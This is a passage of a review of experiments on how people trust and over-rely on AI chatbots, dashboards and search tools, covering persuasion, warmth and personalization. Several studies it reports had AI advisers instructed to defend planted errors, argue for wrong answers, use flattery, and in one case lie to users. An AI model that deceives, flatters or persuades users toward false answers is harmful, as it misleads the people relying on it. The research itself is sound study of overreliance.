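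Differences between individuals fit the same account. People who scored higher on the trust subscale tended to have a slightly higher RAIR (a correlation of 0.15) and a slightly lower RSR (−0.20). When people had first disagreed with the AI, trust had almost no relation to whether their final answer was right (0.03). Knowing which facts mattered to the AI was more useful. People who knew this tended to be more accurate overall (0.33), but they also tended to accept more of the AI's wrong advice.

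*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, August 2026) reports an apparent replication, in which 57 people checked alerts about attacks on drones with no explanations, a dashboard or a chat assistant. Chat was again associated with high agreement and low RSR. However, the published averages and standard deviations for agreement, switching, RAIR and RSR match those of the corresponding groups in the loan experiment to two decimal places. All five test statistics also match, even though the experiments had different numbers of people, groups and decisions. Only the average accuracies with the dashboard (74%) and with chat (71%) differ from those in the loan experiment. Separate experiments would almost never match this closely by chance, so the paper can't count as independent evidence.

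### When dialogue helped

There were good reasons to expect conversation to help. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) interviewed 26 people who use explanations of AI systems in their work. Of these, 23 wanted to be able to ask follow-up questions, and 24 wanted the system to describe how accurate its explanations were. A dashboard can show how accurate an explanation is, but only a dialogue lets people ask about whatever they didn't understand.

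*TalkToModel* (2022) introduced a system that answers typed questions about a machine-learning model, and tested it against a popular dashboard. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no experience of machine learning, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Each answered five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes prediction model with the chat system, and five similar ones with the dashboard. For example, they had to determine whether glucose mattered more than age in the model's prediction for a particular patient.

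Healthcare workers answered 86% of the questions with chat and 75% with the dashboard, and 92% and 66% of those answers were right. If "could not determine" counts as wrong, they got 79% right with chat and 49% with the dashboard. For the professionals, the figures were 94% and 46%. The median time per question fell from 159 seconds to 76.

These are some of the largest gains in accuracy from any chat interface, but they come from looking things up. The system calculated each answer and inserted it into a prepared sentence, so the answer was right as long as the system had interpreted the question correctly, and users didn't have to decide whether to believe it. Nearly half of all mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that took several steps to look up, and chat removed those steps.

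The professionals were right on every question they answered with the chat system, yet only 54% agreed that they would be more likely to use it than the dashboard in future. One wrote that they would almost always prefer to look at the data themselves. So an interface can also help people more than their opinion of it suggests.

In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) found that accuracy and trust rose together. They showed 120 people the identical answers of three image classifiers, along with pictures highlighting the parts of each image that had influenced each classifier. Participants had to use the highlighting to judge which classifier would be most accurate on new images. Half of them then discussed an example in a chat window with what they believed was an AI system but was actually a human expert. The other half spent 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation,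 reading the same explanatory material on their own. Everyone then repeated the task.

| Type of highlighting | Activity | Accuracy before and after | Trust before and after (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | conversation | 38% → 53% | 4.15 → 4.92 |
| LIME | reading | 37% → 40% | 4.37 → 4.36 |
| Grad-CAM | conversation | 82% → 92% | 4.40 → 5.19 |
| Grad-CAM | reading | 81% → 79% | 4.22 → 4.42 |

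(LIME and Grad-CAM are two methods for finding the influential parts of an image.)

The discussion used a different image from the test, so the participants seem to have learned something that carried over. But they also received more information than the readers did, because an expert answered their questions, many of which were about the basics of machine learning and how the highlighting methods work. The result shows that a knowledgeable tutor helps more than rereading. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the conversational form, or whether a chatbot that sometimes makes mistakes would do as well.

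Zhang and colleagues also chose images for which the better classifiers had visibly more sensible highlighting, so a person who understood the explanations could rely on them. In the loan experiment, however, understanding how the AI reached its verdict did not guarantee that a person would notice when it was wrong. Both sets of results make sense if conversation conveys information well but is much less effective at showing people when that information is misleading.

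### Direct answers and search results

Many people now ask a language model what they would once have typed into a search engine, so search is the comparison closest to everyday use. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had 90 people choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. One group used an ordinary search engine and the other used a tool running on GPT-3.5. The tool answered in sentences but could not refer back to earlier questions, so the experiment tested direct answers in ordinary language, without a real dialogue.

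The first four pairs were routine. The fifth included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The researchers knew that the model often gave this car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Right choice, routine pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Right choice, difficult pair | 93% | 47% |
| Average time per pair | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

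The difference was not significant on the routine pairs but was clearly significant on the difficult pair. People rated the two tools almost equally reliable (p = .91), even though many of those using the language model had just received a wrong answer. They greatly preferred the experience of using the language model. Averaging the two ratings, as the housing study's trust score does with similar questions, would have produced a higher trust score for the language model.

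According to the search logs, 30 of the 51 people using the language model asked only one question about the difficult pair. The tool gave 23 of them a wrong answer and seven a right one, and all 30 chose a car accordingly. Most of the 23 had pasted the instructions into the tool, while the seven had reworded them, so success depended partly on phrasing that nobody had reason to think mattered. The 11 people who asked four or more questions all received correct information and chose correctly. Nobody who got a wrong answer asked the tool again about the same measurement of the same car, even though the cargo space it gave was implausibly small.

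Whether such a tool improves choices overall depends on how often it is wrong. If the averages are right, it gains three points on routine questions and loses 46 on difficult ones, so people would do better with the search engine if more than about 6% of their questions were difficult. This threshold is rough, because the three-point gain may be due to chance and the researchers picked the difficult pair knowing that the model tended to fail on it. Current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind than GPT-3.5 did. Asking one of them for a simple product comparison probably saves time with little loss of accuracy, but people who never ask a second question will still have no protection when it is wrong.

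A language model's wording doesn't seem to be enough to raise trust. In January 2024, researchers gave 199 people in the United States three obscure general-knowledge questions, each with a recommended answer. Some people saw answers written by ChatGPT, and others saw short web page extracts selected by Google. Participants weren't told which kind of AI they were getting and couldn't reply to it. After the first question, average trust on a seven-point scale was 5.04 for the ChatGPT text and 4.99 for the extracts. Over the whole experiment, there was no significant difference in trust, and people followed the two kinds of answer at similar rates on every question.

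With only three questions, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But it should have shown some sign of a large increase in trust from fluent text alone. The remaining possible reasons why people sometimes trust chat more are the chance to ask their own questions, the look of a chat window and the reputation of well-known chatbots. The experiment removed all three, so it can't show which matters.

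### Factory managers and a newer model

In the most recent of these comparisons, Figliè and colleagues compared a chatbot with a dashboard, collecting data between December 2025 and February 2026. Both groups of managers answered questions about the same simulated factory data in three tasks of increasing difficulty. The first task was to find the day with the lowest consumption.

| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Seconds, chatbot | Seconds, dashboard |
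|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 | 118 |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 | 181 |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 | 339 |

Averaged over the three tasks, accuracy was 75.6% with the chatbot and 73.0% with the dashboard, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .188). The chatbot's advantage shrank significantly between the easy task and the hard one. Figliè and colleagues suggest this is because a dashboard keeps many figures in view at once, whereas chat users have to remember earlier answers or scroll back to compare them. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, so dashboard users may also have caught up by learning where things were.

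The managers found the chatbot less mentally demanding throughout, though this advantage also shrank as the tasks got harder. The researchers write in their discussion that it disappeared, but their estimate for the hard task still clearly favours the chatbot. People can evidently find a task easier with chat without doing it any better, as the managers did on the hard task.

The chatbot may have helped managers who rated their own data skills as low more than it helped others. Their accuracy was 12 points higher with the chatbot than with the dashboard, while the other managers showed no reliable difference. However, the planned test of whether data skills changed the effect of the interface was not significant, so this needs confirming. If it held up, it would be an important exception, because conversational interfaces are meant to serve people who struggle with charts.

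Managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's (p = .438). They were more willing to rely on the chatbot if they could first verify its output with another tool (p = .009). In an earlier exploratory study by the same group, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), people found the chatbot convenient, but their preferences shifted to the dashboard when they were asked which they would use if confidence mattered most. They wanted to see where an answer came from and be able to defend it to others. Many still used the chatbot's answers to complete the task, even though they doubted the answers were accurate.

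These managers were more cautious about chat than the house-hunters in Delft, perhaps because they are used to justifying decisions to colleagues, or because by 2026 they had seen chatbots make more mistakes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and no valid comparison described here used a newer model. A current model would probably do better on the hard task, where both groups got only about half the available marks. It is unclear whether users would also check its answers less, though they would have better reason to if it were more accurate.

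## Whether people notice that a chatbot is unreliable

In the car-buying experiment, nobody who got an implausibly small figure for cargo space asked the tool about it again. But those people encountered only one error in one session. Someone who uses the same chatbot every week has more chances to see it fail, and could learn how much to rely on it. Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn this over five conversations. Participants learned if they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them as often as one that had been right four times.

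### Five conversations with one adviser

Every question had two possible answers, and the researchers chose questions that people often get wrong. For example, if a large block of ice is floating in a bathtub filled to the brim with water, will the water spill over when the ice melts? (It won't.) Students who tried the questions beforehand got 47% right.

After each participant had answered all 30 questions, the researchers picked five for them to discuss with an AI adviser, GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned to it. In the first two experiments, the first four were questions whose answers the participant felt surest about, two of them right and two wrong. The fifth was one they felt least sure about. GPT-4.5 argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions for some participants, on two for others, and on none for the rest.

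On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's first answer and was right about half the time, regardless of its record. This question therefore measures how much influence the adviser had by then. It can't test whether relying on an adviser with a good record leads to better answers, because the record didn't predict whether the adviser was right.

The 123 students in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after each conversation, but another 128 in Experiment 2 did not. The table shows how many ended up with the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

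| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Saw correct answers | Did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Even after seeing the adviser fail four times, most people in Experiment 1 let it change their mind on the fifth question, partly because they knew so little about that question. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. On the fourth question, where people felt sure of their first answer, only 35% of those who disagreed with the always-wrong adviser switched to its answer.

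Accuracy on the fifth question in Experiment 1 fell slightly, from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it. People followed the adviser 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong, so they lost slightly more right answers than they gained. The difference between those two rates could easily be due to chance (p = .46).

Their average confidence in the answer rose from 21% to 76%. Some of this rise would probably have happened without any advice, because the researchers had picked each person's lowest ratings, and extreme ratings tend to move back towards the average when people answer again. But average confidence across all 30 questions was only about 65%, so people ended up more confident in this answer than in a typical one.

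### Talking people out of a right answer

Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so their participants may have differed in other ways. Experiment 3 removed this problem by randomly assigning 420 students to see the correct answers or not. It also gave the adviser a harder task. The fifth question was now the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

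Half of the participants saw a one-line hint from "an experimental AI assistant" instead of having a conversation. The hint named an answer as correct and gave no reasons. Conversation led 42% of people to abandon their right answer, compared with 17% for the hint.

| Adviser's record | Conversation, saw answers | Conversation, did not | Hint, saw answers | Hint, did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
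| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, the differences between good and bad records were again small enough to be due to chance. With feedback, people distinguished clearly between the two kinds of adviser, but this didn't help them on the fifth question. Those who had learned that their adviser was reliable were the easiest to talk out of a right answer. Averaged over both kinds of adviser, people in conversations gave up the right answer about as often with feedback as without it. From feedback, people learned how good the adviser had been, which is useful if it stays that good, but they didn't learn how to judge its current argument.

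The comparison with the hint doesn't isolate the effect of dialogue, because the hint contained no argument. A written paragraph making the same case might have persuaded nearly as many people. Participants followed the conversational adviser far more often than the hint, even though they rated the adviser as more likely to be mistaken. They also rated it as more likeable and more persuasive.

### Language models and human advisers

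Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants recruited online in the United States. All 263 decision-makers saw the correct answer after each conversation. Their adviser had been right on either all or half of the opening questions. The fifth question was one they felt sure about (90% confident on average), but half of them had it wrong. The researchers didn't say whether the adviser was a person or a machine, but 94% of those talking to GPT-5 guessed that it was a machine.

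Across all five questions, including those on which the adviser agreed from the start, people's final answers matched the language model's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. People also rated the language model as more reliable. The next table covers only the fifth question. Its last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming that each adviser was right exactly half the time.

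| Adviser | Followed after a perfect record | Followed after a mixed record | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 90% | 55% | 78% | 63% | 58% |
| Person | 51% | 45% | 65% | 33% | 66% |

People's accuracy rose from 50% to 61% across both kinds of adviser. The implied figures suggest that they gained less from the language model than from human advisers, although they trusted and followed it more. The eight-point gap between the advisers could be due to chance (a rough test gives a z of about 1.4). If it is real, it is probably because human advisers were bad at defending wrong answers. They succeeded only 26% of the time when they had to argue for a false claim they had rejected.

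The rise to 61% doesn't show that feedback improved accuracy, because everyone in Experiment 4 received feedback. The result may have been better than in Experiment 1 because Experiment 4 used questions on which people had firm views. On the first four questions, when the advice was mostly right, accuracy rose from 50% to 69%, so people benefited from following good advice.

The language model had much more influence with a perfect record than with a mixed one, but human advisers had only a little more. People estimated that the perfect human advisers had made only slightly more errors than the perfect language model, yet rated them much less reliable (4.3 against 5.4 out of 7). Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers may have undermined correct answers by explaining them badly, as when one told a decision-maker that helium "makes it defy gravity".

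### Why reliance starts high and rarely falls

In Experiment 4 by Jones and colleagues, people who disagreed with the language model on the first question switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. After four correct answers, the rate for the model was 90%, which was not a significant increase. The researchers had expected people to begin cautiously and rely on the adviser more as it proved reliable. They conclude instead that trust in these systems starts high and is lost rather than gained.

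This claim may be a little too strong. Advice was true more often on the first question than on the last. When the researchers corrected for this in one exploratory comparison, a good record did raise the rate, from 74% to 90% (p = .041). They also inferred trust from behaviour. In the groups of Experiment 3 that received feedback, 61% to 74% of people who disagreed with the conversational adviser on the first question followed it, but only about 30% followed the hint. If people had simply trusted AI, more of them should have followed the hint, unless the word "experimental" put them off. Much of the early influence probably came from the model's arguments.

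People also don't always start out willing to rely on AI. In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) surveys economic experiments and finds that people sometimes underuse systems that would help them, for instance because they can't see how a system works or want to decide for themselves.

Seeing the adviser proved wrong was the only thing that consistently lowered people's reliance on it, whatever had made that reliance high at first. People seldom see such proof in everyday use. They mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so mistakes are hard to spot. Financial or career advice may take years to show results, and a job application can fail for many reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Some questions, such as who was at fault in a quarrel, may never have a settled answer.

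*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) proposes that people who can't check the truth still judge an adviser by using their own confidence, and think better of one that agrees with them on matters they feel sure about. This works as long as their confident beliefs are mostly right.

In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants could not identify a bad adviser by how often it agreed with their confident answers. Half of the confident answers chosen for discussion were wrong, so an adviser that was always right and one that was always wrong each agreed with the participant twice and contradicted them twice. Without feedback, participants could tell the advisers apart only by what they said. An electrician asking a chatbot about wiring would have a much better chance of noticing its errors. The results without feedback are probably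 a fair guide to how well people detect bad advice on unfamiliar subjects, but probably underestimate how well they detect it on familiar ones.

The adviser was also unlike an ordinary chatbot. It was instructed to persuade, and in Experiment 1 it was told it was "authorised to lie directly to the user". Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. A normal chatbot's mistakes are unintended, and it may admit doubt or change its answer when someone objects. Participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university, no one was paid for correct answers, and conversations in Experiment 1 lasted just over a minute on average. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are no longer leading models, and their successors make fewer mistakes. This reduces the harm from high reliance, but it also gives people fewer chances to learn where a chatbot fails.

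### Noticing a problem and following the advice anyway

People sometimes resisted false claims more than true ones. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 disagreements with a language model from the first and last questions of their experiments. The model won 81% of them when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. This gap grew with people's confidence in their first answer, from about one percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 points at 90%.

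This fits an account in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), in which people weigh their confidence in the system against their confidence in themselves. But self-confidence offers limited protection. Participants gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong, so they were both sure and right on about one question in nine. Participants who said they had studied the subject were no harder to persuade, although those who enjoy thinking hard resisted more.

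Some of the advantage also came from the model conceding. It conceded in 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it had to defend a true one. Without the conversations in which it conceded, the overall advantage was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance (p = .053), though the link with confidence remained. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had by then dropped the questions that most often led a model to concede.

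In Experiment 2, people followed the always-wrong adviser in 53% of disagreements during the opening questions, compared with 83% for the always-right one. By the fifth question, they followed both equally. They had evidently found some of the always-wrong adviser's claims unconvincing without concluding that it was a bad adviser.

People in Experiment 2 were asked afterwards how often the adviser had been wrong, on a scale from one to seven. They gave the always-right adviser 3.0 and the always-wrong adviser 4.0. In Experiment 1, where people had seen the answers, they rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, although 61% had just followed its advice. The bad adviser would have been easier to identify from a questionnaire than from people's choices. But people gave these ratings after the last conversation, so the ratings may partly reflect second thoughts they had only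 after deciding.

People who realized that the adviser was unreliable still couldn't tell why. In Experiment 1, they thought it about equally likely that the always-wrong adviser had made honest errors (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9).

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in a small study of computer security. Fifteen people set up a work laptop with help from a chatbot that gave good advice on three tasks and then, without warning, bad advice on two, such as using passwords of three or four characters. Eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. Participants were most suspicious of advice that contradicted what they already knew, and generally accepted a suggestion to run several antivirus programs at once, which fitted their beliefs. They were asked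 to act on the chatbot's advice and had no internet access, so some may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

### Signs of overreliance during a chat

People's behaviour might reveal a problem they don't report. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who worked with a GPT-4 chatbot. The tasks were to rank items by their usefulness for survival, summarize a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers, such as wrong admission prices, and told it to defend them. For the article and the trip, they measured overreliance by how many errors remained in the finished work. For the ranking, they compared people's scores with and without the chatbot.

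In the trip task, people who relied too much on the chatbot typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less did so one to three times, and sometimes edited what they had pasted. They also tended to read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot. In the ranking task, overreliant users went back to the chatbot for each item, while others read its answer once, then finished the ranking themselves.

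Nine people showed the smallest but most relevant of these patterns. They paused for a long time over the ranking task, typed and deleted text in the chat window, and then accepted the chatbot's answer. Asking a follow-up question didn't protect them, because the chatbot justified its error.

No one can yet use these signs to determine whether a particular user is relying too much on the chatbot. People who paste more text almost automatically include more of the planted errors, so the link between copying and overreliance partly results from how overreliance was measured. The researchers also selected the patterns from 154 clusters of behaviour, and participants had a time limit and were told to use the chatbot.

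### Giving up "I don't know"

Most of the experiments so far required participants to answer. Outside the laboratory, people who think they don't know enough can put off a decision or ask someone else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. Some could see an answer from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got these questions wrong.

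In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for saying "I don't know."

| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
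| 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the groups without payment, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. People must have given up some answers that they would otherwise have got right, because the share of right answers would have stayed the same if they had used the AI's answers only to fill gaps in their knowledge.

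In Experiment 2, Marcoccia and colleagues also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, confidence averaged 29.6 and people got 28% right, so as a group they were well calibrated. With AI, confidence averaged 75.9 and people got 10% right.

Payment led people to ask for the AI's answer less often and get more questions right, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. In Experiment 3, the published rates imply that paid participants lost an average of about 3 cents each without AI and about 36 cents with it, whereas they would have lost nothing by declining every question.

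In these experiments, the AI gave one short answer rather than holding a conversation, and in Experiment 4 the answer appeared without anyone asking for it. Seeing a plausible answer on the screen was apparently enough to make people feel that they could respond.

The fall in accuracy is weak evidence about current chatbots, because the researchers picked questions that this model would get wrong. Newer models they tried, including GPT-5.5, were often right on all but the hardest question. It would usually be sensible for people using such a model to say "I don't know" less often. Nobody has yet tested whether they would still decline to answer the few questions that a good model gets wrong.

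### When conflicting advice lowers confidence

People sometimes become less sure of themselves after getting AI advice. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School. Their 440 participants talked briefly with another player in a money-sharing game, predicted how much that player had given them and rated their confidence. They then saw an estimate labelled as coming from AI, which the researchers had set above or below their prediction, and predicted again. Confidence was lower afterwards, especially among people who rejected the advice.

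Participants whose confidence matched their accuracy used that confidence sensibly. Of those with low confidence, 48% moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence.

The film and money experiments differ in ways that could explain the opposite results. In the film experiment, people saw an answer before committing to their own, and many had no idea what the correct answer was. In the money game, people had already made a prediction based on a conversation they had taken part in. The estimate they then saw contradicted that prediction and came with no explanation.

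Both effects appear in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. In Experiment 1, people were least sure of their answers to the fifth question, and their confidence rose by 55 points after an adviser disagreed with them. In Experiment 3, people's confidence in the correct answer they had been surest of fell from 95% to 81% after the adviser disputed it. Conflicting advice may therefore make people less confident if they already have a firm view and more confident if they don't. But part of both changes could be extreme ratings moving back towards the average. Neither Jones and colleagues nor Soleimanof and Neufeld had a group that answered twice without advice, which would have shown how large that part was.

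## Warmth, agreement and personal tailoring

Flattery, the tactic most closely associated with success in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, has no bearing on whether an answer is correct. A chatbot can praise a question, use the person's name, mention their job and agree with them just as easily before a wrong answer as before a right one. These cues should change someone's trust in the advice only if they appear more often with good advice than with bad. For a warm tone, the rule is:

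odds that warm advice is right = odds before noticing the tone × (share of right advice that is warm ÷ share of wrong advice that is warm)

If a chatbot uses the same tone for everything, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Between people, warmth, agreement and personal tailoring often carry some information about how good the advice is. A doctor who remembers a patient's job has probably also remembered their allergies, and a friend who flatters someone into a bad decision may lose the friendship. A chatbot gets its tone from a few lines of instructions and doesn't risk a friendship by giving bad advice. People who respond to its warmth may be using a rule that works fairly well with other people.

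If warmth makes people follow right and wrong advice more often by the same amount, they become more like Ben in the worked example, who gains only when the AI is more accurate than he is.

### The same answers with and without emojis

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. A chatbot running on GPT-4.1 showed each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Some people saw the answers in neutral language, while others saw the same answers rewritten to include emojis, open with "Amazing question!" and end with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could question the chatbot, search the web or use another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

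Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a chatbot's wrong answer (odds ratio 2.1, p = .030). The estimate for right answers was nearly the same (1.9, p = .057), so warmth probably made people readier to accept whatever the chatbot told them, although Yazan and colleagues emphasize that the effect was significant only for wrong answers.

It had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = .225). The chatbot was right half the time, so more agreement with its right answers could make up for more agreement with its wrong ones. Each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

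The researchers did not test whether warmth raised trust, but they did ask participants how much they trusted chatbots in general. The results fit the accounting identity well. Participants with more trust were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and across all six questions trust had no detectable relation to accuracy (p = .453).

Participants differed greatly in how much they checked. Eighty-two people looked up all six questions on ordinary websites, and 63 looked up none. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot again, which is a poor way to catch its mistakes. They rated their trust after the quiz, so the quiz may have influenced the ratings. People visited ordinary websites more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. But they were no more likely to look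 up a wrong answer than a right one (p = .922), and warmth had no detectable effect on checking.

Visits to ordinary websites had no relation to accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict. People who often consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. Their greater accuracy may therefore come from other differences between people rather than from the tools.

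When participants explained how they had decided what to believe, only seven mentioned the chatbot's warmth, and four of those counted it against the chatbot. The experiment may also understate the effect of warmth, because participants found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm, rating it 4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the warm one.

### Tailoring the tone and tailoring the argument

A chatbot can tailor advice by adapting its tone to the person, choosing arguments that fit their life, or changing what it recommends. A familiar example may help someone understand the advice, but only changing the recommendation can make the advice suit them better. Two experiments from 2026 tested the effects of tone and argument while keeping the underlying case the same.

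In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the United Kingdom whether a fictional city should set aside the money that experts had recommended to cover the risks of a flood-barrier project. Participants made a decision, questioned an assistant running on GPT-5.4, and decided again. The assistant always argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and it used the same arguments with everyone. Its tone was either warm or neutral, and for some participants it explained its arguments in terms of their job, studies or hobbies.

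Neither warmth nor tailoring had a detectable effect on trust or reliance. Of the people who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they used. The researchers couldn't measure accuracy because neither the experts nor the assistant had a correct answer.

People's confidence in the experts did change, falling most after they talked to the plain assistant. Warmth alone or tailoring alone made the assistant about seven points less persuasive on a 100-point scale. With both, it was about as persuasive as the plain version. Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to people's backgrounds may have diluted the arguments, but they did not test this. They also cite a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that training language models to write warmly can make them less accurate. If companies train commercial chatbots this way, a warm tone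 could be weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

Tailored arguments had a clearer effect in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026). In this experiment, 240 American investors ranked three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments, discussed the ranking with GPT-5.4, and ranked the companies again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned by rotating through all six possible orders.

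The AI matched its style to the personality of half the participants, for instance by using more exclamation marks with extraverts. Independently of this, it tied its arguments to facts about the participant's life, such as age, income, job or values, for half of them. Everyone received the same evidence about the companies.

| | Style not matched | Style matched | Arguments not tailored | Arguments tailored |
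|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 41% | 53% | 35% | 59% |
| Movement towards the AI's ranking (4 at most) | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Trust in the AI's performance (0 to 7) | 5.32 | 5.33 | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| Moral trust in the AI (0 to 7) | 5.03 | 5.00 | 4.98 | 5.05 |
| Feeling of having been influenced (1 to 7) | 4.79 | 4.86 | 4.46 | 5.20 |

Tailored arguments made people rely more on the AI but did not detectably change their trust in it. People noticed that the AI had influenced them, but this didn't make them think better or worse of it. Matching the AI's style to people's personalities had no reliable effect on trust or reliance. There was a 12-point difference in the share of people who changed their ranking, but it was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

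One result suggests that tailored arguments had limited influence. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, and these ratings moved towards the AI's ranking by almost exactly the same amount with and without tailoring. Tailoring may have changed how people ordered companies they liked about equally, but not how much they wanted to invest in them.

Rahman and colleagues chose companies that investors could reasonably rank in any order, so this experiment doesn't measure accuracy either. But the AI's ranking came from a rota rather than an analysis of the companies or the person, so there is no reason to think moving towards it improved anyone's choice.

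The two experiments may have had different results because the AI used different kinds of personal details. Someone's hobby is irrelevant to a city's flood budget, but their age and income affect how they should invest. An argument that mentions their age or income can therefore sound like a good reason, and sometimes it is one. Here, though, GPT-5.4 had to connect people's lives to whichever of the six rankings it had been given.

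### Getting used to a chatbot

Personalization can improve some impressions of a chatbot without raising trust overall. *Conversing with chatbots* (Kern, 2025) describes a study by Fanny Lalot and Anna-Marie Bertram at the University of Basel, in which participants read example conversations with a fictional chatbot and imagined using it themselves. When the chatbot addressed users by name and referred to earlier conversations, participants saw it as more competent and benevolent, and were more willing to use it and share personal information with it. But they did not see it as having significantly more integrity or trust it significantly more overall.

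Integrity and competence mattered more to trust than benevolence did, which may be part of the reason. Participants had only read about the chatbot, and their judgements could change after they used it.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, followed 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in, and a third had neither. People's ratings of the chatbot's competence and of how close they felt to it rose day by day in all three groups, and personalization had no detectable effect on either.

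It didn't make people more gullible either. After the last conversation, participants judged an AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. They believed their bonus depended partly on choosing plausible ones. The three groups accepted similar numbers of impossible suggestions. In an exploratory comparison, people whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones (p = .027), but this was one of many uncorrected tests.

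On the first day, people with either personalized version of the chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than people with the ordinary version. Both personalized versions had instructions to tailor their replies, which may have caused the difference. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may put people off by seeming to know too much too soon, but the version with a memory had nothing stored on the first day. The gap narrowed over the five days for people whose chatbot had the questionnaire summary.

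Familiarity therefore raised the chatbot's ratings more than personalization did. The researchers did not assess whether the relationship advice was good, so we can't tell whether the chatbot deserved its rising ratings.

### Whether the more popular financial adviser was better

To test whether people prefer the adviser that helps them most, a study needs a standard for judging their decisions. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, had participants play an investor with particular preferences, such as steady dividends. Participants explained these preferences to a chatbot, discussed four companies with it, and then ranked the companies. A financial expert had scored how well each company fitted the preferences. The researchers measured decision quality as the correlation between the participant's ranking and the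 expert's, which is 1 if they are identical and averages 0 if the participant ranks at random.

In one part of the study, 31 people each used both an extroverted adviser and a conscientious one.

| | Extroverted | Conscientious | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to use the adviser (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 4.89 | .005 |
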